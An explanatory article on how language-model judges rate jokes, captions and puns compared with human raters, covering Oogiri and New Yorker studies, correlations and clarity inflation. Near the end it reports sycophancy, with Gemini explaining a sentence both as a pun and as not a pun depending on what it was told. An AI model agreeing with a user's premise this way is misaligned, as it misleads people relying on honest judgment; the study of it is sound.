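# How language models misjudge jokes, captions and other creative work

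## How does a language model rate a joke, and what is its rating compared with?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that scores or compares outputs in place of a human rater. Researchers use LLM judges mainly because human raters are slow and expensive. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) lists dialogue, summarization, reasoning and code generation among the tasks where earlier work found substantial agreement between LLM judges and human preferences. In most of those tasks, a rater can point to a specific flaw in the worse answer, such as a bug or a missing fact. There is little to check in a joke except whether people find it funny, so its rating depends heavily on which people are asked.

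### What the judge receives and returns

The judge receives a single message containing instructions, a topic (the line of text or image that the joke or caption responds to), one or more replies to that topic, and usually scoring criteria. Some designs add a reference answer, which helps with arithmetic but hardly at all with jokes. The judge returns a score or a choice, sometimes with a written explanation. Because the criteria are in the message, a researcher can change them without retraining the model. However, *JudgeStealer* (2026) notes that the wording of the instructions, the order of the replies and the randomness in how a model generates text can all change the verdict.

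In *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, a study of Japanese comedy, Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave the judge one topic and one reply and asked it to rate the reply for originality, clarity, relevance, intellect, relatability and overall funniness. Each rating was a whole number from 0 to 4, and short descriptions defined 0, 2 and 4 on each scale. On clarity, a 0 meant that the reply was still incomprehensible after several readings, and a 4 meant that it was immediately clear. The instructions allowed no output except the six numbers, so there is no written reasoning to inspect.

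An absolute rating is a score given to one reply on a fixed scale. Its usefulness depends on the criteria. A sample template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls for a score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Those criteria suit a factual answer but would be almost useless for judging a punchline.

The main alternative is pairwise comparison, in which the judge receives two replies to the same topic and picks the better one. In *Humor in AI*, Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) told a model that it was judging a cartoon caption contest, gave it five worked examples from other cartoons, and asked for a single letter, A or B. People can also compare pairs. In *HumorRank* (2026), human raters read a news headline and two anonymous jokes about it, shown in random order, and chose the funnier joke or declared a tie.

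An absolute rating scores each reply separately, so it can show that two replies are both terrible. It also allows comparisons across topics, provided that a 3 means the same thing each time. A pairwise comparison doesn't need a consistent scale, but the reply it favors may still be terrible.

### Oogiri and the caption contest

Much of the research uses two comedy formats that already have an audience. One is Oogiri, a family of traditional Japanese comedy games in which someone sets a topic and players answer with a witty line. Japanese television has carried a weekly version since 1966, and several websites run it as an open competition. The topic may be text, an image, or both. One text topic in the study by Sakabe and colleagues is "A taxi driver who has awakened", and one reply is "I can make this traffic jam 'disappear.' Should I?" The driver seems to have awakened to a hidden power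 and is offering to use it for a passenger.

The nearest English-language equivalent is the caption contest in *The New Yorker*. Each week since 2005, the magazine has published a cartoon without a caption and invited readers to supply one. Zhang and colleagues collected 365 of these contests, with about 6,000 captions in each. Visitors to a website rate captions as unfunny (1), somewhat funny (2) or funny (3), and the editors consult those ratings when they pick three finalists. The average caption scores 1.21, and even the ten best in a contest average 1.82, below "somewhat funny".

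### Whose sense of humor is the reference?

Human raters often disagree about jokes, sometimes so much that it is unclear what a model could be expected to match. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people compared 60 pairs of jokes and agreed on 31.7%. If each had chosen at random, all three would have picked the same joke 25% of the time.

*Memes-as-Replies* (2026) found that people agreed no better than chance on what was funny. It paired each of 250 invented social media posts with each of 400 manga panels and had five crowd workers label every combination funny or not funny. Across the 500,000 labels, Fleiss' kappa was −0.022, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This figure probably overstates the problem, because most of the pairings were arbitrary and gave the workers little to agree about. Agreement can be respectable with better material. In *On the Wings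 of Imagination* (2026), 20 people who scored cartoon captions reached a kappa of 0.49.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in taste. In *個別選好の異質性を考慮した大喜利ユーモア選好要因の分析*, 村上 (Murakami), 上垣外 (Kamigaito) and colleagues (2026) sorted 276 regular voters on an Oogiri site into seven groups by voting history, then estimated which features of a reply each group rewarded. One group liked long replies and bits of dialogue, while another disliked long replies. The correlation between two groups' preferences ranged from −0.39 to 0.41, so some groups tended to favor what others marked down. The boundaries between groups are not sharp, and the exact number of groups is not very meaningful. Still, an average over all these voters may not match any individual voter's taste.

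A claim that a model "agrees with humans" is incomplete unless it specifies which humans. Studies of humor mostly compare a model's ratings with one of three references.

**Audience votes** come from people who chose to take part, often in large numbers. What a vote means depends on the site. Bokete, a large Oogiri site, displays running vote totals, which gives early and already popular replies an advantage. Sakabe and colleagues therefore added material from Oogiri-Chaya, which hides the totals until voting ends. Votes can be hard to interpret even when the totals are hidden. On a third site, described in *Oogiri-Master* (Murakami, Kamigaito and colleagues, 2025), a topic draws about 96 replies and 172 votes, and the winner gets about ten. A reply with no votes was nobody's favorite, but some voters may still have found it funny.

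**Paid crowd raters** supply most absolute ratings because they will score anything on any scale, but they are a poor substitute for the audience. Murakami and colleagues showed crowd workers two replies to the same topic, one that the site's voters had liked and one that they had not, and took the majority verdict of 21 workers. It matched the voters 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When asked whether single replies were funny, the workers matched the voters 54.5% of the time. Pooling 21 opinions should have removed most of the effect of individual taste, so the low agreement is more likely because, as the researchers suggest, the two groups find different things funny.

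Experts are scarce, and studies tend to have only one or two. Zhang and colleagues took ten captions that the contest crowd had ranked at the top and ten from around 1,000th place, and asked which group was funnier. *The New Yorker*'s former cartoon editor chose the crowd's favorites 94% of the time. Paid workers chose them 57.5% of the time, and no variant of the task raised that above 64%. One editor's results can't show how experts in general would do, but they do show that a person can learn to recognize a pattern in the crowd's ranking, so low scores from paid workers don't prove that funniness is random.

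### Why a joke needs its topic

In the best-known psychological account of jokes, which Jerry Suls proposed in 1972, a listener gets a joke in two stages. Ritchie (1999) restates the account in *Developing the Incongruity-Resolution Theory*. First, the punchline creates an incongruity because it does not follow from what came before. Then the listener finds a rule that makes it follow. In one of Suls's examples, a jury acquits O'Riley of armed robbery, and O'Riley asks, "does that mean I can keep the money?" The question is out of place coming from an innocent man, but it makes sense once we realize that he committed the robbery.

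Ritchie complains that nobody has stated the theory precisely and that writers use "incongruity" for several different relations. *The seemingly appropriate but virtually inappropriate. Notes on characteristics of jokes* argues that incongruity and resolution are not enough for a joke, because the resolution must also be faulty in some way. Direct evidence from Oogiri is modest. Murakami and colleagues found that popular replies scored higher than unpopular ones on incongruity resolution, 3.71 against 3.35 on a five-point scale, but the scores came from GPT-5, which is itself an LLM judge.

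The loose version is enough here, because in every version the incongruity and its resolution both depend on how the punchline relates to something outside it. Without the trial, O'Riley's line is an ordinary question about money. In Oogiri and caption contests, the punchline relates to the topic. One winning *New Yorker* caption reads, "Do you think death rays would be considered electronics or sporting goods?" Captions that language models wrote for the same cartoon mention aliens, a food court and a mall. The winning line works for aliens in a shopping mall, but it would be baffling under a drawing of two people in bed.

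Similarly, psychologists' standard definition of creativity requires a product to be both new and useful, or at least suited to its purpose. For a joke, the second requirement amounts to fit, or how well the reply answers its topic. Nakagawa and colleagues (2019) found that relevance to the topic, clarity and novelty contributed most to the funniness of Oogiri replies, according to Sakabe and colleagues' summary of the Japanese study.

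A reply can be novel without fitting its topic. If the taxi driver's line were moved to a topic about a dentist's waiting room, it would, if anything, be more surprising, since nobody else would have thought to mention traffic, but it would no longer be an answer. People notice this easily. Murakami and colleagues paired a popular reply with an equally popular one borrowed from a different topic, and crowd workers chose the reply that belonged 95% of the time. The same kind of workers had struggled with pairs from the same topic. A judge that rewarded surprise and paid little attention to the topic would make mistakes on the comparisons that human raters judge most reliably.

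### Correlation and bias

Researchers most often compare a model's ratings with human ones using Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho). It measures how closely two raters agree on the order of the replies, ignoring the size of the scores. In this invented example, people and a model both rate five jokes from 0 to 4.

| Joke | Human score | Human rank | Model score | Model rank | Difference in rank (d) |
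|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1 | 3.6 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2.5 | 2 | 3.9 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2.0 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 1.5 | 4 | 3.2 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 1.0 | 5 | 3.4 | 4 | 1 |

When no scores tie, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of jokes and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here the sum is 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, exactly opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give something near 0. Whole-number scales produce many ties. Tied replies then share the average of their ranks, and ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.

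The model in the table scores every joke too high, even though a correlation of 0.8 would count as excellent for humor. It overrates the joke people liked best by 0.6 points and the one they liked least by 2.4. Anyone who used these scores to decide which jokes were good enough to publish would publish all five. *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on search and recommendation, makes the general point that agreement or correlation does not show that a numeric score is calibrated. We have to check the scores themselves as well as their order.

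A bias here means a systematic difference between a judge's ratings and those of a stated human reference. If a judge randomly scores some replies a point too high and others a point too low, its ratings correlate poorly with people's, but the errors tend to cancel when averaged over a few hundred replies. A bias remains after averaging, and more data makes it easier to measure. Bias also depends on the reference, so a judge could be biased relative to paid crowd workers but agree fairly well with a site's own voters, or the reverse.

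Sakabe and colleagues raise three suspicions of this kind when they compare text topics with image topics, each prompted by the scores of a different model. They suggest that GPT-4.1 overvalues the clarity of short captions, that Gemini 2.5 Pro is prone to "context-negligence", and that Claude Sonnet 4 may have a "preference" for humor about text. Stated so that they could apply to any judge, the suspected biases are these:

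- **Clarity inflation:** the judge scores replies as clearer than human raters do.
- **Context neglect:** the judge rates a reply highly although it does not fit its topic.
- **Modality preference:** the judge scores replies to text topics and replies to image topics differently, in a way that humans do not. If people also find the picture captions funnier, a judge that gives them higher scores is only agreeing.

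## How closely do model ratings of jokes follow human ratings?

In the Oogiri study, model ratings did not follow human ratings very closely. Sakabe and colleagues compared three LLM judges with Japanese raters and found correlations of 0.224, 0.169 and 0.266 on overall funniness. Even these figures overstate how well the models judge jokes, because much of the agreement comes from telling jokes apart from serious answers, and the models were far worse at telling good jokes from bad ones.

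### The Oogiri experiment

The topics came from two websites, Bokete and Oogiri-Chaya. For Bokete, the researchers used an existing dataset, Oogiri-GO, and kept the 1,329 topics that had at least ten replies and a winner with at least 100 votes. About three-quarters of these were images. From Oogiri-Chaya they kept the 551 topics with 100 or more replies, most of them text. Oogiri-Chaya hides vote totals, and it also hides other players' replies until submissions close, so a low vote count is better evidence that people found a reply unfunny there than on Bokete.

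From this pool, Sakabe and colleagues picked topics with especially popular winners, half text and half image. They report 200 topics, but the number was probably about twice that. The judges' average scores are all multiples of 1/200 for text topics and 1/199 for image topics, which implies 399 replies of each type. Perhaps they took 200 topics from each site.

Each topic had eight replies. Four native Japanese speakers, recruited through the crowdsourcing site Lancers, rated each reply on six 0-to-4 scales. No rater saw more than one reply to the same topic. Three model judges, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, then rated the same replies on the same scales and under the same instructions. The table gives the average human rating for funniness and each judge's rank correlation with the human ratings within each type.

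| Reply type | Human average | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (most votes on the site) | 2.563 | 0.030 | 0.058 | −0.039 |
| Mid (average votes) | 1.913 | 0.026 | 0.060 | −0.022 |
| Low (fewest votes) | 1.232 | 0.127 | 0.036 | 0.106 |
| Unrelated (a winner from another topic) | 0.681 | 0.175 | −0.035 | 0.117 |
| Serious answer by GPT-4.1 | 0.976 | 0.450 | 0.433 | 0.479 |
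| Joke by GPT-4.1 | 1.621 | −0.074 | 0.035 | −0.034 |
| Joke by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.803 | 0.084 | 0.087 | 0.061 |
| Joke by Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.504 | 0.026 | −0.027 | 0.147 |
| All types together | | 0.224 | 0.169 | 0.266 |

With 399 replies, a correlation below about 0.1 is indistinguishable from zero. No model judge reaches that level among the top-voted jokes, so the models' scores are not a reliable guide to which of those jokes the raters liked best.

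The human averages for funniness varied about as much among the top-voted jokes (a standard deviation of 0.648) as among the serious answers (0.654), where the correlations were more than 0.4. The low agreement on the jokes therefore doesn't seem to be because they were all about equally funny. The raters weren't answering at random either, since GPT-4.1's intellect scores for the same jokes correlated with theirs at 0.405. Overall, each of the three judges agreed with people least on funniness.

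Sakabe and colleagues suggest that people and models use different criteria. Funniness correlated most strongly with relatability in the human ratings, but with originality in all three judges' ratings. The researchers also suggest that recognizing what *isn't* funny is easier and more objective, which would explain the correlation within the serious answers. I think this second explanation is incomplete, because that correlation means people and judges agreed about which serious answers were funnier than others. Some of those answers may have been funny by accident, since a sober answer to an absurd topic can come across as deadpan.

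### How pooling raises the correlation

A crude judge that gave 1 to every serious answer and 3 to everything else would not distinguish better jokes from worse ones. Across all eight types, though, its scores would correlate with the human ratings at about 0.25, because people also rated the serious answers below most of the jokes. This is the Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than the crude judge, both reaching 0.242, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.293.

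The published tables contain enough to work out where the agreement comes from. Covariance measures how far two sets of scores rise and fall together, and dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation. When every type has the same number of replies,

overall covariance = average covariance within types + covariance of the types' averages.

For GPT-4.1, the first part of the covariance is 0.065 and the second is 0.128, for a total of 0.193. Dividing this by the product of the two overall standard deviations, 0.860 and 0.930, gives the published correlation of 0.242. The serious answers are one-eighth of the replies but account for about 60% of the covariance.

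Without the serious answers, the correlation falls to 0.11 for GPT-4.1, 0.06 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4. With only the High, Mid and Low replies, which are all human jokes written for their own topics, the correlation is about 0.1 for all three models.

The pooled figure is useful for filtering non-jokes out of a large pile of text, but the figure of 0.1 is more relevant to choosing the best of twenty jokes. Pooling doesn't always raise a judge's correlation. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave high scores to Unrelated replies, which lowered its overall correlation.

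### Can the judges put human jokes in order?

Sakabe and colleagues also report how accurately each judge predicted the order of the High, Mid and Low replies. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 54.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 51.9% and GPT-4.1 50.9%. They interpret these scores as showing some ability to discern the hierarchy. They don't define the measure, so the scores could be impressive or worthless.

| What counts as correct | Accuracy by chance |
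|---|---|
| The better reply in each pair (High–Mid, High–Low, Mid–Low) | 50% |
| Each reply's place in the order of three | 33.3% |
| The whole order of three, with no ties | 16.7% |
| The whole order of three, with ties allowed | Depends on the scores; 50% for a judge that gives 2 or 3 at random |

The third reading would mean the judges did well, but GPT-4.1's scores rule it out. With whole-number scores, a strict order requires a gap of at least two points between High and Low. GPT-4.1's average gap was 0.18, and its scores don't vary enough for half the topics to have a gap of two. The second reading also fits badly with such small differences. Under the remaining two readings, the first and the last, the judges were at or slightly above chance. If the measure is pairs, Claude Sonnet 4's 54.1% is probably a small real advantage, while GPT-4.1's 50.9% is what guessing would produce.

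People did much better on the same material. Their average ratings for the three tiers were about 0.65 points apart. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped and independent, the average of four raters would rank the higher-voted joke first in about 80% of pairs. By comparison, the crowd workers tested by Murakami and colleagues matched a site's voters only 59% of the time. The most likely reason for the gap is that Sakabe and colleagues picked topics with very popular winners and compared them with the replies that got the fewest votes, which made the differences easier to see.

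### How much could noisy human ratings explain?

A low correlation doesn't have to be the judge's fault. If four people rate a joke today and four others would have given it a quite different average, even a perfect judge can't match both groups. Charles Spearman, who devised the rank correlation, also worked out the size of this effect, known as attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the human ratings × reliability of the judge's ratings).

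Reliability here is the expected correlation between one panel's average ratings and those of another panel of the same size. It rises with the number of raters. If any two raters' ratings correlate at r, the average of k raters has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Suppose that any two Oogiri raters correlate at 0.2, a number chosen only for illustration. The average of four ratings would then have a reliability of 0.8/1.6 = 0.5. A judge whose ratings perfectly matched the true average opinion could correlate with that four-rater average at √0.5, or about 0.71. Claude Sonnet 4's 0.266 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.38, which is higher but still low.

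The actual reliability of the ratings is unknown because Sakabe and colleagues report averages and standard deviations but no measure of agreement among the four raters. The published conference version doesn't include one either. The team has released its annotations, so other researchers could calculate agreement if the files include individual ratings.

We can still set a lower bound on the reliability of the human ratings. The human averages for the eight types range from 0.681 to 2.563, and each comes from 399 replies, so rater noise contributes almost nothing to the differences between them. Those differences account for about 41% of all the variation in the human ratings, so the reliability must be at least about 0.41. A perfect judge could therefore reach a correlation of at least √0.41, or 0.64, across all types. The actual judges reached 0.24 to 0.29, and rater noise can't explain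 a gap that large.

This argument doesn't work within a single type, because it relies on differences between types. The four raters may well have barely agreed on which top-voted jokes were best. If so, we can learn little about the judge from a correlation of 0.03. I would treat the near-zero figures as a lack of evidence that the models have a sense of quality among good jokes, not as proof that they have none.

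### A much higher figure from comedy writers

In *JEST*, Toplyn and Amir report far better agreement. They assembled 80 two-sentence texts, each an ordinary remark followed by a response. Seven professional joke writers, with more than 120 years of television experience between them, rated the texts from 0 (not funny) to 3 (very funny). They were asked to predict how typical American adults would react, rather than report their own amusement.

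Toplyn and Amir then tested seven models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family in March 2026. The best, GPT-5.1, had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the experts. Its weighted kappa, which measures agreement on the scores themselves and penalizes large misses most, was 0.74. The smallest model, GPT-5-nano, had a correlation of 0.52 and a kappa of 0.29. Five of the seven models had a kappa above 0.60, which is "substantial" agreement by a common rule of thumb.

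More consistent human ratings explain some of the difference from Oogiri. The final scores come from three of the seven experts, whom Toplyn and Amir selected because they used the whole scale most evenly. Those three correlated with one another at 0.72 on average, against 0.50 for all seven. The selection raised the scores but hardly changed the order of the texts, since the averages of the three and of the seven correlated at 0.95. The panel's reported reliability is 0.87, so a perfect judge's ratings could correlate with its scores at about 0.93.

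I suspect the choice of texts matters more. Toplyn and Amir wanted equal numbers of texts at four levels of funniness, so they had GPT-5.1 write plain, realistic continuations for the unfunny quarter. A joke-writing program called Witscript wrote the rest. One of the unfunny texts says that parents want healthier school food, then adds that children might as well eat better. Texts like this resemble the serious answers in the Oogiri study, but they make up a quarter of this set, compared with an eighth of that one.

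By majority vote, the three experts rated 25% of the texts as 0, 20% as 1, 20% as 2 and 35% as 3. A judge that only separated jokes from non-jokes, giving 0 to the first group and 2 to every other text, would get a rank correlation of about 0.78 and a kappa of about 0.75. GPT-5.1's results are almost identical. It may well have done more than this, but these two figures can't show it. A correlation for only the texts that the experts rated 1 to 3 would be far more informative.

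### When both jokes are good

Models agree with people much less in studies that compare one joke with another, which avoid the problem of easy non-jokes. In *HumorGen*, Llama 3.3 70B, the model that had ranked jokes for the project's training data, judged the same 60 pairs as three people. Most pairs contained two competent jokes. The model agreed with the majority on 35 pairs (58.3%). *HumorGen* describes this as well above chance, but with so few pairs the margin of error runs from about 46% to 70%, so the model could have been guessing.

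There was also very little human consensus for the judge to match. All three people agreed on only 31.7% of the pairs, which means any two people agreed about 54% of the time. The judge agreed with individual votes 52.4% of the time, nearly as often as another person did, mainly because people agreed with each other so little. *HumorRank* similarly found no significant difference between human–judge and human–human agreement on 90 pairs.

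*HumorGen* also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 for the judge and the people together. Alpha measures agreement beyond chance, and these agreement rates should give a value below 0.1 for a choice between two jokes. The calculation may have used the winning model's name as the label, as *HumorRank* did. This would inflate alpha, because having many possible labels makes chance agreement look much rarer than it is when a rater chooses between only two jokes.

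Even an expert can struggle with such pairs. Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, asked a professional with long experience of the *New Yorker* contest to pick the crowd's favorite from two captions. The results depended on how far apart the captions stood in the crowd's ranking:

| Who chose | Top 10 against about 1,000th | 30th–39th against 300th–309th |
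|---|---|---|
| Expert | 60% | 40% |
| 21 graduate students | 54.7% | 52.3% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 69.1% | 54.6% |

The expert got every pair right in another set, built from the contest's finalists. Vural and colleagues attribute the drop to a difference in taste, with experts valuing craft and originality while the crowd prefers accessible jokes. That may be right, but the human study had only 15 questions per task. If the expert answered the same 15, these scores mean nine and six correct answers, neither reliably different from guessing. The expert was also a member of the research team.

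These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 94% that *The New Yorker*'s former cartoon editor achieved in the study by Zhang and colleagues, because that editor compared ten top captions with ten weaker ones as groups. One odd caption affects the result much less in a group of ten than in a single pair.

o3 had 350 pairs of each kind. Its 69.1% is clearly above chance and above what the students managed, so a model can predict a crowd's preference better than an individual person does. Some of that may come from having seen *New Yorker* material in training. Once the captions were closer in rank, most of the advantage disappeared.

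### Newer judges

The three model judges in the Oogiri experiment date from April and May 2025, and newer models have replaced them all. No one appears to have published a rerun with models from late 2026. The exact correlations therefore describe older models, and a current model might do considerably better.

The closest thing to an update uses a different game, Cards Against Humanity, in which players complete a sentence on a black card with a punchline, often crude, from a white card. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) took 4,947 rounds from the game's website in which a player had picked the funniest of ten white cards. They gave the same choices to five models (Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2) twice each, reordering the cards the second time.

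The five models picked the same card as the player in 13% to 18% of rounds, where guessing would give 10%. Claude Opus 4.5 did best. Each round records only one person's choice, so it is unclear how well even an ideal judge could do, and 18% may be better than it sounds. But a simple rule based on each card's popularity with players matched 19.1%, so players' shared tastes predict at least that many choices, and none of the models fully captured those tastes.

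The models' inconsistency accounts for some of the shortfall. After a reshuffle, each model repeated its earlier choice in only 50% to 63% of rounds, and all five favored certain positions in the list, such as the third card for DeepSeek-V3.2 and the last for Grok 4. Yet any two models agreed with each other in 21% to 45% of rounds, more often than any of them agreed with the players. Four of the five picked jokes about bodies and sex more often than people did, and all five picked fewer about politics and identity. Fettach and colleagues also checked whether the models suited some groups of players much better than others, by gender, race, politics and country among other things. They found no sign that they did, but had too few players to detect small differences.

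## Do judges give too much credit for clarity?

Model judges give too much credit for clarity in Oogiri. On the 0-to-4 clarity scale, the three models averaged 1.3 to 1.5 points more than the human raters. Sakabe and colleagues suspected this problem only in GPT-4.1's ratings of short image captions, but their tables show that all three judges inflate clarity, and by just as much for text topics.

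### Image captions are not a special case

The suspicion that judges give too much credit for clarity comes from GPT-4.1's ratings of roughly 800 AI-written captions for image topics. The captions were in four groups, three of jokes and one of serious answers. Each group averaged 4.000 for clarity with a standard deviation of zero, so GPT-4.1 gave every caption the top score. People's average clarity ratings were between 2.313 and 2.737 for the three groups of jokes, and 2.960 for the serious answers.

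GPT-4.1 was nearly as generous with text. Its averages for the same four groups on text topics ranged from 3.975 to 3.995. Each group had 200 whole-number scores, so those averages and their standard deviations can only mean that 789 of the 800 replies got a 4 and the other 11 got a 2 or a 3. Inflation, measured as the judge's average minus the human average, was 1.38 points for AI-written replies on both image and text topics.

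The other judges gave similar scores. Claude Sonnet 4 also gave a 4 to every image joke by GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's averages for the AI-written image captions ranged from 3.970 to 3.995.

The word "short" in the original claim is a guess, because Sakabe and colleagues never measured caption length. Other studies suggest that models don't generally favor brevity or simplicity. In *HumorRank*, a judge scored some jokes of more than 160 words above tight punchlines. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that models used to rate answers preferred the more verbose one 60.1% of the time, and that their preferences were badly calibrated for vague and jargon-heavy writing.

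### How large is the inflation?

The table gives the average human clarity score for each type of reply, over all topics, and how far each judge's average exceeded it.

| Reply type | Human average | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3.029 | +0.85 | +0.91 | +0.79 |
| Mid | 2.571 | +1.30 | +1.34 | +1.08 |
| Low | 2.018 | +1.68 | +1.74 | +1.46 |
| Unrelated | 0.898 | +2.26 | +2.37 | +1.77 |
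| Serious answer by GPT-4.1 | 2.836 | +1.16 | +1.14 | +1.11 |
| Joke by GPT-4.1 | 2.435 | +1.55 | +1.54 | +1.55 |
| Joke by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.719 | +1.27 | +1.27 | +1.26 |
| Joke by Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.452 | +1.54 | +1.53 | +1.54 |

The gap widens as the human average falls, partly because of arithmetic. A judge that gave every joke a 4 would exceed the human average for Claude Sonnet 4's jokes by 1.55 points, and GPT-4.1 exceeded it by 1.54. People found Claude's jokes harder to understand than the top human ones, but GPT-4.1 gave both sets nearly the same scores. Its gap was therefore larger for Claude's jokes (+1.54) than for the human ones (+0.85), which doesn't mean that it favors Claude's style.

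Some of the inflation may come from human raters' mistakes. The scale stops at 4, so for a perfectly clear joke, a mistake can only lower the average. If one of the four raters misses a reference and gives a 0, the joke's average drops to 3. Near the bottom of the scale, mistakes push the human average up instead, so the true gap for Unrelated replies could be larger than the table shows.

### What can a judge do with identical scores?

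If every caption gets a 4, we can't use the scores to identify the clearest one. Their correlation with the human ratings is also undefined, because the scores don't vary. People did find some captions clearer than others. The human averages for the AI-written image jokes had standard deviations of 0.71 to 0.85.

Adding the text topics hardly improves the agreement. Across all 399 of Claude Sonnet 4's jokes, GPT-4.1's clarity scores had a rank correlation of 0.021 with the human scores. GPT-4.1 scored only three of the jokes below 4, so the correlation depends entirely on those three.

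The judges did better when they used more of the scale. GPT-4.1's clarity scores correlated with people's at 0.399 among the Low replies, 0.383 among the Unrelated ones, and 0.379 over all eight types. The overall correlation was well above its correlation for funniness. GPT-4.1 can evidently tell some confusing replies from understandable ones, although it can't tell a fairly clear joke from a very clear one.

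A cutoff based on these scores would also work poorly. GPT-4.1 gave Unrelated replies an average of 3.158, so at least 58% of them must have scored 3 or 4. Most of these mismatched replies would pass a threshold of 3, even though people gave them an average of 0.898.

### Readable sentences and sensible answers

The human raters and the models may have understood "clarity" differently. The scale rates whether the meaning is clear, which could refer to the sentence or to its point as an answer. If the taxi driver's line were moved to the dentist's waiting room, the sentence would still be clear, but its point as an answer would not.

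Researchers who evaluate ordinary writing often separate these two qualities. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) defines fluency in terms of individual sentences, including whether their meanings are clear, and coherence in terms of whether the sentences make sense together. The Oogiri scores suggest that people mostly rated whether a reply made sense as an answer, while the models mostly rated whether the sentence was readable. This is an inference from the average scores, because nobody asked the people or the models what they were rating.

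The best evidence comes from the Unrelated replies. They had won the vote on their original topics, so as sentences they should be about as readable as the High replies, but people scored them 2.13 points lower for clarity. The gap was only 0.72 points for GPT-4.1, 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.

The ratings of serious answers support the same conclusion. A plain answer should be at least as easy to read as a joke, and all three judges scored the serious answers as clearer than the top-voted jokes. People rated the jokes as clearer, at 3.029 compared with 2.836 for the serious answers. Perhaps some raters saw a serious reply in a comedy game and wondered whether they had missed a joke.

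The wrong topic affected the models' scores, so they weren't rating readability alone. They may also understand some jokes that people don't. A model trained on a vast amount of Japanese text could recognize an obscure reference that four crowd workers miss, which would make a high clarity score reasonable. But that can't easily explain the scores for Unrelated replies, which usually have no connection to the topic for the model to recognize.

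Mismatched replies seem to get more credit for clarity when the topic is an image instead of text, especially from the models. The human average rose only from 0.750 to 1.046, while GPT-4.1's rose from 2.705 to 3.613, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 2.945 to 3.588 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 2.165 to 3.176. This may be because picture captions are often complete lines of dialogue, while an answer to a text question may be a fragment that needs the question. If the replies shown with images were borrowed from other image topics, they would be easier to read on their own, but Sakabe and colleagues don't specify where the replies came from.

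A simple experiment could test the readability explanation by having the judge score each reply for clarity twice, once with its topic and once without. If the two scores were nearly the same, the judge would be rating how readable the sentence is rather than how clearly it relates to the topic.

### Does a clear joke get a higher funniness score?

Inflated clarity scores would do little harm if they didn't affect funniness scores. Clarity alone doesn't earn a high funniness score, as the serious answers show. GPT-4.1 gave these answers an average of 3.997 for clarity, the highest of any type, and 1.404 for funniness, the lowest. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them 3.980 and 1.333, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave them 3.950 and 1.331.

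Clarity could still raise the score of a reply that is recognizably a joke. Among the seven types other than serious answers, those that GPT-4.1 rated clearer also tended to get higher scores for funniness. But the three clearest types were all jokes by language models, and judges may favor those for other reasons, including self-preference. Seven averages aren't enough to separate these explanations. That would require the scores of individual replies, or pairs of jokes rewritten to differ only in clarity.

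### Literal translations that lose the pun

Puns are another way to test whether a judge rewards a sensible sentence that is no longer a joke. In *Puns Lost in Translation*, Ermakova, Kuzmin and Kamps (2026) tested judges on French translations of English puns. One pun was "A skier retired because he was going downhill." A word-for-word translation can keep the literal meaning but lose the joke. A human translator instead used *remonter la pente*, which means both climbing back up a slope and recovering from hardship.

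For each of the test's 307 English puns, Ermakova and colleagues compared a professional translation that kept the wordplay with a literal machine translation. French-speaking annotators judged that 36% of the literal translations preserved both the meaning and some wordplay. This can happen when a French word has the same double meaning as the English one.

Four models received the English and French texts and answered whether the French was a good translation. Separately, they received only the French and answered whether it was wordplay. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers, with the annotators' labels for comparison.

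| Judge | Professional translation is good | Literal translation is good | Literal translation is wordplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 100% | 36% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42% | 27% | 86% |
| GPT-5.1 | 35% | 22% | 74% |
| Qwen3-4B | 43% | 44% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 3% | 81% |

When asked about translation quality, Qwen and Llama did not usefully distinguish the professional versions from the literal ones. Gemini and GPT-5.1 favored the professional versions by 15 and 13 points, gaps that are probably real but small compared with the annotators' 64-point gap.

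All four models found wordplay in far too many literal translations. In a second set of translations, from 2025, the stronger models did find wordplay more often where it existed. GPT-5.1 found it in about 89% of the translations that had it and 45% of those that didn't, and Gemini in 93% and 75%. The Llama results are less reliable because about 30% of its answers to this question were just the letter "O", which the researchers counted as the start of *oui*.

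Ermakova and colleagues suggest two reasons for the false alarms. The first is that models may assume the translation of a pun is also a pun, but this can't explain the answers to the wordplay question, because its printed instructions contain no English text. The second is sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the premise of a question. When they told Gemini that "I think my learning curve has turned into a circle" was a pun, it explained why, and when they told it the sentence was not a pun, it explained that too. The wordplay question was less leading, but it did describe the model as an expert in wordplay.

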